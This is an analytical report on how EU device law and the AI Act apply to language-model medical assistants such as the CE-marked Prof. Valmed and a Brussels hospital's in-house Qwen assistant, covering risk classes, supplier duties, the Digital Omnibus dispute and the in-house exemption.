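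A state licence could replace Utah's temporary waivers, but it would not change the federal definition of a device. Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe drugs with a state's approval. In April 2026 the bill was still in committee.

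## A certified medical assistant built on a language model in Europe

Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment, took the ordinary European route to market, a CE marking under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Utah's two prescribing companies, by contrast, could treat patients because the state waived some of its own rules. VDE, a German technology association, describes Prof. Valmed in its announcement *Medical co-pilot* (2025) as the first AI tool for clinical decision support that a notified body has certified in Class IIb. In January 2026 it was still the only language-model system for individual decision support with medical device status in the EU, according to *Blocking the Reflection*, an article on digital twins in mental health.

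UpDoc's language model talks with patients while fixed rules set the dose. Prof. Valmed's language model writes the recommendation itself, and a doctor decides whether to follow it.

### The product and the companies behind it

The maker is a start-up in Langen, near Frankfurt. The AI Quality & Testing Hub, which VDE and the state of Hesse founded, developed the software for the start-up, and VDE's health division helped with the quality system and technical documentation. VDE's announcement is therefore partly an advertisement for its own services. It omits the notified body's name and the certificate number, but a hospital can still identify the body by its four-digit number, which must appear beside the CE marking.

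A doctor types a question in ordinary language. The software searches a library of about 2.5 million medical documents, such as guidelines and studies, and the language model uses the results to write an answer with references. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented facts less likely, but the software can still retrieve the wrong document or the model can misstate what a document says.

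The instructions for use set out the product's intended purpose. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post by the competitor iatroX, reports that the product gives doctors and medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. Users must have medical training and may not base a decision solely on its answers.

The public statements about individual patients are harder to reconcile. According to iatroX, the terms of use say that the product does not generate patient-specific recommendations. But T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026), which announced a partnership with Deutsche Telekom in August, describes recommendations that use a patient's age, gender, history and records. The company may have added this function since it wrote the terms. Because promotional statements count under the MDR, the certificate has to cover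 the use that the marketing describes. T-Systems does not say whether a notified body assessed the link to patient records.

The maker has not disclosed which language model the assistant uses. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) found that public information pointed to GPT-4. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, names "ChatGPT4.0". If these sources are right, OpenAI supplies the central component of a certified European device without being its manufacturer.

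### Rule 11 and the choice of class

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. *KI in der Medizin*, a German guide for small companies from Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, summarises the three upper classes. The diagnostic software described in medicalvalues' *Decision support in day-to-day medical practice* is in Class IIa and covers more than 750 diseases.

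| Class | Test under Rule 11 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software outside the tests below | An app that estimates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive |
| IIa | Gives information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | medicalvalues' diagnostic software |
| IIb | A wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | Prof. Valmed |
| III | A wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Software that reads brain scans to guide treatment of an acute stroke |

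Under a separate test in Rule 11, software that monitors the body is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.

Read literally, the rule would put Prof. Valmed in Class III. Doctors in every specialty can use it, so some will ask about sepsis or a suspected stroke, and a wrong decision about either can kill. The same reasoning would apply to software that covers 750 diseases. European guidance on medical software, MDCG 2019-11, avoids this result by making the class also depend on how much the software contributes to the decision. In a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in Class III, software that drives the next step is in IIb, and software that only informs the doctor is in IIa.

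The company has not published its reasons for choosing Class IIb. The instruction not to rely on the product alone would help keep it out of Class III, though a tired doctor may still follow its answer without checking other sources.

### What the notified body checks

A notified body had to approve Prof. Valmed before the company could sell it. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* explains that notified bodies audit manufacturers, evaluate their technical documentation and monitor whether products continue to comply. For Class IIb devices, they examine the documentation of at least one representative product in each group of similar devices. A large manufacturer may therefore sell some Class IIb devices whose files no outsider has read in full, but a start-up with only one product must have that product's documentation examined.

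The maker must show that its software gives accurate, reliable and clinically relevant answers for the stated purpose. Kirschner and colleagues point out that there is no public account of how Prof. Valmed's maker did this. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but not for Class IIb software. As a result, outsiders know less about this review than about the FDA's review of UpDoc.

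The maker is also responsible for software it buys. Most companies follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, which calls a component like this "software of unknown provenance". The maker has to record which version it uses, specify what the component must do, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger patients.

That works for a database, whose supplier can list the commands that fail, but a language model's provider can't list the questions the model will answer wrongly. The device maker has to look for those failures itself by testing the finished product. It can also restrict what the model can access and do, as Prof. Valmed does by using a closed library and refusing to answer some questions.

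The MDR also provides for unannounced audits of a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate. But it seems unlikely that a German auditor would inspect a large American AI company just because a start-up in Langen pays to use its model.

### How well the certified product answers

Kirschner and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed in June 2025 on 130 neurology questions drawn from American guidelines, asking each one four times. They had no financial relationship with the company. Prof. Valmed answered 76.2% of the questions correctly, 14.6% inaccurately and 6.9% (nine questions) wrongly. It refused to answer the other three, which were all about diagnosing brain death.

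Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models or configurations that the same group had tested earlier, but none of those eight could retrieve vetted documents. The only one that did significantly better than Prof. Valmed was a reasoning model that could search just two neurology websites. This suggests that much of Prof. Valmed's advantage came from retrieval, which an uncertified product can also use. The group's earlier studies had made the questions public, so they might have been in the training data of Prof. Valmed's model.

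*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) found similar results using 60 written cases, many of them about rare diseases. Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 23.3% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7% and OpenEvidence, a free medical assistant, in 35%. None of the differences between pairs of products was statistically significant, though the study may have been too small to detect modest ones. Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, which matters because doctors are supposed to use the references to check the answer.

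Prof. Valmed's best result comes from a test of 53 exam questions on multiple sclerosis (Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Education Research*). It got 91.3% right, against 81.1% for GPT-4o, but its figure excludes seven questions it did not answer. An exam would count those as failures, which lowers its score to 79%, but on a ward a refusal may be safer than a confident mistake.

None of these studies measured whether doctors make better decisions with the product. Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* describes a randomised trial that would measure this with 82 physicians working through standard cases, but the trial had not begun enrolling in early 2026. The tests so far give a hospital little reason to expect better answers from the certified product than from its uncertified rivals. But certification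 means that a company has legal duties to control the product's risks, report serious incidents and correct faults.

Certification may also slow improvement. Kirschner and colleagues warn that a significant change to the model may require a new assessment, so certified products could fall behind. Prof. Valmed may already have fallen behind if it still uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But one advantage of keeping the model fixed is that the maker's test results still apply to the product in use.

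### How the AI Act adds a second layer

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require assessment by an outside body before it is sold. Prof. Valmed meets both conditions, as would any AI device in Class IIa, IIb or III. Most Class I software meets only the first.

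The AI Act relies on the MDR's risk classification and does not change a device's class. A company that successfully argues that its software belongs in Class I avoids both notified body assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Under Rule 11, that argument is hard to make for software that informs treatment.

The law puts these duties on the system's "provider", which includes a company that has an AI system developed and sells it under its own name. The company that sells Prof. Valmed is therefore the provider, even though the testing hub wrote the code and the language model probably came from OpenAI. Article 25(3) has a separate rule for AI that is a safety component of a product, such as software that stops an infusion pump when it detects an overdose. In that case, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's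 name. That rule is not needed for Prof. Valmed because the software is the whole device.

OpenAI is also a provider under the Act, but of a general-purpose model, so its duties are different and far fewer. In a discussion of one product, "the provider" can therefore mean either company.

MDCG 2025-6, a set of 36 questions and answers that the European Commission published in June 2025, explains how device makers can comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. National authorities endorsed the document, but it is not binding and does not state the Commission's official position. Its main practical advice is to keep one file, adding the AI Act's requirements to the technical documentation, risk management and quality system that a maker already has under the MDR. The notified body then checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR's procedure.

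The added requirements concern matters that device law covers only in general terms. The system must keep automatic logs, people must be able to oversee it, and its maker must look for bias and risks to fundamental rights. After sale, the maker must also monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Hospitals must monitor the system too and tell the maker about problems.

These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, so Prof. Valmed obtained its certificate without having to meet them. A device already on sale by then will have to meet them once its maker changes the design significantly. Replacing the language model might well count as such a change, which gives the maker another reason to keep an old one.

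### Where a single file is not enough

The combined file works well for information that the device maker has. But the notified body will have powers under Annex VII of the AI Act that seem designed for device makers that trained their own models. It can demand full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If all other reasonable ways of checking prove insufficient, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again.

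A company that rents GPT-4 can show an auditor its document library and its own test questions, but not OpenAI's training data or the model's weights, and it can't retrain the model. MDCG 2025-6 offers no solution to this problem because it doesn't discuss general-purpose models.

Certification could depend on whether the Act's rules on training data cover the data that the model provider used. If they do, it is hard to see how anyone could certify a device that contains another company's model, since the device maker could never show that billions of web pages represent its patients. A narrower reading would cover only the data that the device maker uses to adapt and test its product. The Act offers some support for this reading, because systems developed without training a model have to meet the data rules only for their test data, and a device maker could argue that it trains nothing.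 One could reply that the product still relies on a trained model, whoever trained it. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Act elsewhere provides for companies building high-risk systems on other companies' models.

Model updates create a similar difficulty. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance, even if the device maker did not choose it. Changes that the maker planned and the notified body assessed at the start are exempt. MDCG 2025-6 describes this exemption as being for systems that continue to learn after sale. A rented model that its provider replaces is not learning in that sense, and the device maker may have had no chance to plan for the replacement. Whether Europe will accept "the next version of the same model" as a planned change is as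 uncertain as it is in the United States.

### Whether Annex XII gives the device maker what it needs

The European documents are compulsory, unlike the FDA's proposed master file. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required a provider of a general-purpose model to prepare information for companies that build on it, and to keep that information up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum contents.

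Notified bodies have no public checklist for rented language models, but a device's technical documentation must explain its design, architecture, performance, risks and data. The table compares Annex XII with those requirements.

| Annex XII item | Use in a medical device file | What the device maker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Shows whether the provider expected a similar use | Results on medical tasks |
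| Acceptable use policy | Shows whether the provider permits medical use | Little, if the policy is clear |
| Release date, distribution and related software versions | Helps to identify the version the maker tested | A promise to keep that version running |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Describes the component | Evidence of how the model behaves |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Shows whether a long patient record fits | Evidence that the model reads the whole record accurately |
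| Means of integration and interaction with other software | Explains how the model connects to the document library | Notice of changes to the provider's own content filters |
| Licence | Shows that commercial use is lawful | A right to continue if the provider withdraws the model |
| Type, origin and curation of training and test data | Suggests which kinds of text the model learned from | The data, and so a way to check for leaked test questions |

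The device maker gets most of the information it needs to describe the model, but little that would help it show that the model is safe. The list does not require the provider to disclose that its model confuses mg/dL with mmol/L, performs worse in German than in English, or tends to agree with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. The provider must keep the documents current, but this is weaker than a duty to give advance notice, because the provider could publish a new document on the day it releases the new version.

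Article 53(1)(b) does set a broader standard, requiring the information to give downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. A device maker could reasonably argue that a known fault in converting units is a limitation it needs to understand. The provider can reply that the Act protects its trade secrets, although that is a poor reason to conceal a safety fault. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also agree to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

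The FDA's file would cover known healthcare failures and commitments on updates, but it would be voluntary and confidential. In Europe, the device maker has a right to receive the documents, but they don't have to cover either subject. A device maker that sold the same product in both markets would benefit from combining the two approaches.

If Prof. Valmed really uses GPT-4, OpenAI may not yet have to give the company behind it the documents that European law requires. GPT-4 was on the market before August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make such models comply.

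### The written agreement

Article 25(4) could fill many of the gaps in Annex XII. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply.

Published copies of the paragraph differ on whether it mentions models. The version in *Article 25*, on a site about data protection law, lists an "AI model" among the things a third party may supply, but the version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* does not. The difference probably doesn't matter, because both versions cover components, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, treats models as components. In both versions, the paragraph's open-source exemption also excludes general-purpose models, which would be unnecessary if the paragraph did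 not apply to them.

A useful agreement for Prof. Valmed would provide a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and keep the old version available while the notified body reviews the new one. It would cover the logs needed to reconstruct an answer and let the notified body examine confidential information without passing it to the start-up. It would also require the model provider to report any fault that might affect medical answers.

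Article 25(4) requires what is necessary "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art" but does not prescribe these terms, so the companies may disagree about what is necessary. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them. The law also doesn't require a model provider to accept medical customers, so a start-up still has little bargaining power.

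Still, a device maker in this position is better off than one in the United States, where the duty to have a supplier agreement falls on the device maker alone. Once the European rule applies, it will bind both companies, so a model provider that knowingly supplies a high-risk system and refuses any agreement will be breaking the law.

### Models released as open source

A device maker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids unannounced updates and can give the notified body the model's weights. However, it might lose the right to documents.

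Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* identifies four exemptions for open source in the Act. The most important here is Article 53(2), which exempts a company from preparing the Annex XII documents if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so downloadable weights alone are not enough. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Models that pose a systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

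Open models are exempt on the reasoning that anyone can inspect them. A device maker can read a model's architecture and size from the published files, but it can learn much less about the training data. The public summary may list websites and scientific articles as sources without showing whether the data included the device maker's test questions or enough text about children. The device maker can run its own tests for known faults, but it has no right under Article 53 to ask the developer for the results of earlier tests.

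Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components from its requirements, but not general-purpose models, as Recital 89 in the Act's preamble confirms. The developer of an open model can therefore be exempt from writing documents for device makers but still formally have to agree with them on what information they need.

This probably won't help much. The developer may have published the model two years earlier and never heard of the device maker, which downloaded a copy from a third party's website. Arguably the developer does not "supply" that device maker. Even if the law applies, someone would have to find the developer and persuade it to sign. A large company that sells support for its open model might agree, but a university group that has moved on to other work probably wouldn't.

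The exemptions do not extend to the finished product. Article 2(12) excludes many open-source AI systems from the Act, but not those on the market as high-risk systems. A company that gave away its insulin assistant with all the code would have the same duties as one that sold it, and the MDR also applies to free devices. A device maker that builds on an open model therefore still has all its own duties, but gets less help from the model's developer in meeting them.

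### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to correct a breach. The Commission can restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July expanded the office's enforcement role.

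A device maker can use these powers indirectly, because the Act lets downstream companies complain to the AI Office about a breach. The maker of Prof. Valmed would have a straightforward complaint if a model provider refused to supply its Annex XII documents. Its complaint would be much weaker if the documents were complete but the model kept recommending the wrong antibiotic, because the Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

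Providers of the most capable models have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold. These providers must reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and test their models, including through simulated attacks.

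The tests mostly concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. An occasional dosing error in one hospital would not count as a systemic risk, but an update that made hundreds of medical products less reliable at once might count, because the Act's definition includes harm to public health that can spread from a model to the products built on it. Nobody has yet tested that argument. The provider would also need to hear about the errors, but device makers report serious incidents to national device authorities, not to the AI Office.

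The Commission's most drastic remedy, ordering a model's withdrawal, would also hurt the makers of devices that use it. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of the model inside Prof. Valmed, perhaps for a reason unrelated to medicine, the device's maker would need a replacement model. The notified body might have to assess the replacement before doctors could use the product again, even if all of the product's medical answers had been correct.

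## The dispute over applying the AI Act to medical devices

The maker of Prof. Valmed may never have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. Since late 2025 the EU's institutions have been arguing over whether makers of AI devices should follow both the AI Act and the MDR, or the MDR alone. Supporters of applying both laws initially prevailed in 2026, but a reform of the MDR has reopened the question.

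### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR is in Section A, so a company that makes a high-risk AI device must meet the AI Act's duties in full as well as the MDR's.

Section B covers sectors such as civil aviation. An AI system in a Section B product can still be high-risk, but few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. These are mainly the rule that classifies it as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and some closing articles that amend the sectors' own laws. Under the aviation amendments, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. Until it writes them, the high-risk classification places few duties on an aircraft maker.

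The Commission has to consider only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the system itself, including its data, logs and human oversight. Later articles place duties on organisations. Hospitals, for example, must monitor the system, and a device maker and its model provider must have a written agreement. These duties do not carry over automatically.

### How devices stayed in Section A

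In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that left medical devices in Section A. The law firm DLA Piper identifies three parts that mattered to device makers: a delay to the high-risk duties, wider use of supervised testing, and clarification of how the Act and the MDR fit together. The Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk duties to depend on whether standards and guidance were ready.

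Parliament went much further, voting on 26 March 2026 to abolish Section A and move its laws to Section B, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by IPN, a Portuguese institute. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned members that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a compromise on 7 May. It kept medical devices in Section A and replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Only machinery received a full exemption from direct application of the Act, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

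Accounts differ on when the compromise became law, partly because adoption took several steps. Parliament approved it on 16 June, in a resolution that replaced its March amendments, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

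Machinery makers will still face AI requirements, which the Commission must write into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's duties begin for medical devices. The Commission has to cover Articles 8 to 15, as well as quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. This instruction is much firmer than the one for aviation, and it shows how a move to Section B could be done carefully.

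### What the new law changed for devices

In the omnibus, legislators postponed the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to the preamble, the exemption for devices already on sale covers every later unit of the same model, as long as the design stays unchanged. A company that launches an assistant in July 2028 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the new duties. Older systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, though it is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

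The law also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health. A chatbot that explains an infusion pump's menus might now fall outside the definition, but one that tells a nurse how to clear an alarm probably wouldn't. The change does little for Prof. Valmed, because the software is the whole device. It would probably not help a product like UpDoc either, because a glucose reading that the language model records wrongly can lead to a dangerous dose, even if the maker calls the model user assistance.

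Device makers may gain more from the new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, according to the Official Journal, though Orrick gives the deadline as August 2028. Risk management and quality systems are the obvious candidates, since the MDR already requires both, while automatic logging is less likely. The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to remove the hospital's duties under Article 26.

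Notified bodies that assess devices under the MDR may check the AI requirements for now if they have already shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Their applications must state which kinds of AI they can assess, and generative AI has its own code under the law. A body that can assess image-reading software may therefore be unable to certify a product like Prof. Valmed.

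### The second attempt

On 16 December 2025, a month after the omnibus and before the first dispute was settled, the European Commission published a separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023. It would mainly simplify the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. It would also amend Annex I of the AI Act to move both regulations to Section B, the same change that Parliament later sought and gave up in the omnibus talks.

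According to Taylor Wessing, this proposal would make the device rules the main framework, and notified bodies would cover AI-specific requirements in the ordinary MDR assessment. The Commission would have to set most of those requirements through further legislation. Taylor Wessing notes that the result will depend on whether that legislation and the matching standards are ready before August 2028.

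The proposal would also revise Rule 11, putting some software in a lower risk class. This could matter as much as the move to Section B, because a product that dropped from Class IIa to Class I would usually not be subject to the high-risk duties even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

Some products would remain high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including the triage of emergency patients, and applies whatever the device's class. The duties for those uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for other devices.

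Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, criticised the result for its exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee did not restore the Act's full role. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text, and devices remain in Section A until a reform takes effect.

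A company that wants to launch an AI device in late 2028 has to prepare for the AI Act now, even though the reform could remove many of the Act's requirements shortly before or after they take effect. If the company waits and the talks stall, it may not have a certificate in time for the launch.

### Duplicated work or lost checks

*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the device industry's trade association MedTech Europe, defends the move to Section B with two examples. A company that sells AI software for finding cancer in tissue samples already has to prove the software's clinical validity, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The maker of an AI-enabled glucose monitor has the same duties. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer, since the risk comes from the device as a whole. In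 its view, Section B would keep the oversight but put it all in one framework.

The association is right that the two laws overlap, and the legislators acknowledged this when they created the power to limit duplicate duties. But the association overstates the problem by describing a separate procedure, since one notified body can already check a single file against both laws' requirements.

Some of the AI Act's requirements also go beyond repeating the MDR. For example, cancer software might perform well on average but miss more tumours in one group of patients. A thorough clinical evaluation under the MDR could find this, but the AI Act expressly requires the maker to look for such biases. The omnibus's preamble lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders among the risks that the Act is meant to address as a supplement to product law.

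The industry also complains about delay. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* predicts that double compliance will make regulation more complex and slow access to the market. This is plausible, particularly for generative AI, because device makers will depend on how many notified bodies obtain the right designation. But the risk of delay is a better reason to wait until those bodies are ready than to grant a permanent exemption, and the omnibus has already given them another year.

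The TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It welcomed parts of the Council's position but objected to the weaker safety requirements for AI. It would rather give lighter and cheaper assessments to manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety than lower requirements for everyone. That would suit an established company better than a start-up with its first product.

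Both associations have money at stake. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn fees from assessments, and MedTech Europe's members pay those fees. Health Action International, a non-profit group that sells no assessments, makes much the same objection as the TÜV-Verband.

The outcome for patients depends mostly on what replaces the AI Act's requirements. If legislators moved devices to Section B with an instruction as detailed as the one for machinery and the same deadline, most of the checks on the product could remain. If they only told the Commission to take the requirements into account, as in aviation, Health Action International's warning would be accurate until the Commission wrote the rules. The MDR would still apply to AI devices in the meantime, but notified bodies would have no AI-specific requirements to enforce.

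### What each outcome means for a model provider

Chapter V of the AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers, separately from the chapter on high-risk systems. Annex I doesn't affect these duties, so OpenAI or any other provider would have to document its model for device makers wherever in Annex I the MDR is listed. The outcome of the dispute would change the provider's dealings with device makers in other ways.

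| | MDR in Section A | MDR in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for device makers (Article 53) | Required | Required |
| AI Office's powers over the model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Written agreement with the device maker (Article 25(4)) | Required from August 2028 | Not required, unless device law adds a similar duty |
| Notified body's power to ask for training data (Annex VII) | Applies through the device maker | Falls away, unless device law restores it |
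| Hospital's duty to monitor the system (Article 26) | Applies | Falls away, unless device law restores it |

The largest loss from a move to Section B would be the duty of model providers to have a written agreement with the device makers they supply. The omnibus strengthened this duty by naming AI models among the things a supplier may provide, which is why published copies of the paragraph differ. It also made breaches punishable by fines, with the same ceiling as those the Commission can impose on model providers. Even the detailed instruction for machinery doesn't mention Article 25, so copying it for devices would not restore the duty.

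If devices stay in Section A, the Commission could in theory limit Article 25, which its new power covers. It would have trouble justifying such a limit, because the MDR places no comparable duty on a model provider.

The omnibus also expanded Article 25(2), which applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general chatbot under its own name for diagnosis. The original provider must then share technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This information and access are closer to what a device maker needs than the list in Annex XII. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms may be enough to do that.

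Section B would help companies that rent their models, because a notified body could no longer use the AI Act to ask them for training data they have never seen. This may benefit them more than the reduced paperwork. However, they would lose their legal claim to the model provider's help while remaining responsible under the MDR for the provider's mistakes.

The documents under Article 53 might also become less useful, because they are partly meant to help the device maker meet its duties under the AI Act. If the device maker had hardly any such duties, the model provider could argue that it needed to disclose less. The device maker could still insist on an explanation of the model's limitations, or rely on its contract.

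A model provider that sold its own medical device in Europe would have the duties of both a model provider and a device manufacturer. Under the omnibus, the AI Office now has exclusive authority under the Act over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including ordinary chatbots. Products covered by the laws in either section of Annex I are excluded. If a regulator decided that a chatbot was a medical device, the AI Office would still supervise the model, but national authorities would generally take over supervision of the product.

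## A hospital that adapts a general-purpose model for its own use

The dispute over the AI Act concerns products that companies sell, but a hospital can also download a general-purpose model itself, connect it to its records and give the result to its own doctors. The hospital is then a deployer with no device maker to rely on, unless the law treats the hospital as the maker. Whether it does depends mostly on what the hospital tells its staff to use the system for, and much less on how much the hospital has changed the model.

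### A language model in a Brussels hospital's records

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs an assistant of this kind. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* how they built it on Qwen3-235B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Many Chinese hospitals have done something similar with DeepSeek's models.

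The hospital did not retrain Qwen. When a doctor asks a question from inside a patient's record, the software adds the patient's sex, age, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and vaccinations to the request. It also includes as many as 20 documents from the hospital's own files and draws on the ten most recent letters and reports from other providers in the region. The model can search the hospital's procedures, the medical literature and a Belgian drug database. It runs on a $400,000 server at the hospital, so Alibaba can't change it without the hospital's knowledge.

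In a one-month pilot of the assistant with 28 physicians, more than 70% of interactions were for summarising, finding information or drafting notes. The hospital then opened it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. Griot and his co-authors deliberately did not measure clinical outcomes. They found that users sent less feedback once the assistant had become routine, and concluded that the hospital needs automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

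It is a close question whether this assistant is a medical device. It does more than store or search patients' data, so the answer depends on whether the hospital intends it for a medical purpose. Finding last year's scan report is ordinary record-keeping, but recommending an antibiotic for a patient is treatment, and the assistant has enough information to attempt that. Even a summary can do harm if it leaves out a drug reaction mentioned only in the eleventh most recent letter from another hospital.

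IDM, a non-profit subsidiary of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf (UKE), supplies software called ARGO that drafts discharge letters from patient records. IDM maintains that ARGO is not a medical device because it only produces drafts and suggestions, a physician makes the final clinical decision, and nothing leaves the system without human approval. The conclusion may be right for discharge letters, but the better argument for it is that ARGO's purpose is paperwork. Human approval is a poor reason, because doctors also make the final decision when they use Prof. Valmed, which is a Class IIb device.

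Doctors will sometimes use a documentation tool for something else. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national device authorities, addressed a similar situation in its non-binding *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). If one doctor uses a CE-marked device outside its intended purpose, the MDR generally doesn't apply to that use, though national rules may. If the hospital as an institution changes the purpose, it has to meet the MDR's conditions for devices that hospitals make themselves. The group takes the same view of products sold only for research. By analogy, a doctor at Saint-Luc who asks the tool about an antibiotic doesn't make the hospital a device maker, but a hospital policy telling doctors to ask it such questions probably would.

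### The in-house exemption

Suppose a hospital with the same equipment as Saint-Luc tells its diabetes ward to ask the assistant for insulin doses. The hospital has now given the assistant a medical purpose. A company in this position would need a notified body, but Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts the hospital from that requirement and from most of the regulation if it meets several conditions.

| Condition | What the invented hospital would have to do |
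|---|---|
| Made and used within one legal entity | Keep the assistant away from any clinic that is legally separate |
| Suitable quality management system | Document the design, control suppliers and test important changes |
| No equivalent CE-marked device meets the patients' needs | Search the market, explain in writing why other products fall short, and review this regularly |
| Relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I | Manage the risks and show that the doses are accurate enough |
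| Public declaration | Publish the assistant's name and intended use, and justify any requirement it doesn't fully meet |
| Review of clinical experience | Collect errors and correct their causes |
| No production on an industrial scale | Make no more than its own patients need |

Nobody has to approve the assistant before the ward uses it. The national authority can ask for the hospital's documents, and an EU country can restrict particular types of in-house device. MDCG advises hospitals to check whether national law requires them to notify the authority about the device or report incidents.

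The condition about equivalent products could be the hardest to meet. The hospital has to show that the products on sale can't meet the specific needs of a group of patients, or can't meet them well enough. Saint-Luc gives customisation and validation as reasons for hosting its own medical AI, and other hospitals want to keep patient data off American servers. These reasons are sensible, but they concern the institution more than the patients. A device that a hospital makes purely to save money does not qualify.

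The hospital in our example would have a better case if the dosing products on sale were only for adults at home and its own patients were on a ward, eating irregularly and taking steroids. If a suitable CE-marked product appeared later, the hospital should start moving to it, but would not have to switch off its assistant at once.

The hospital would also need evidence that it may not have collected. High usage doesn't show that doses are correct, and if staff stop sending feedback, as partly happened at Saint-Luc, the hospital may not learn about errors. Like a device maker that builds on a downloaded model, it would know little about how Qwen was trained or what faults it has. The exemption doesn't lower the safety requirements, so the hospital would have to find those faults through its own tests.

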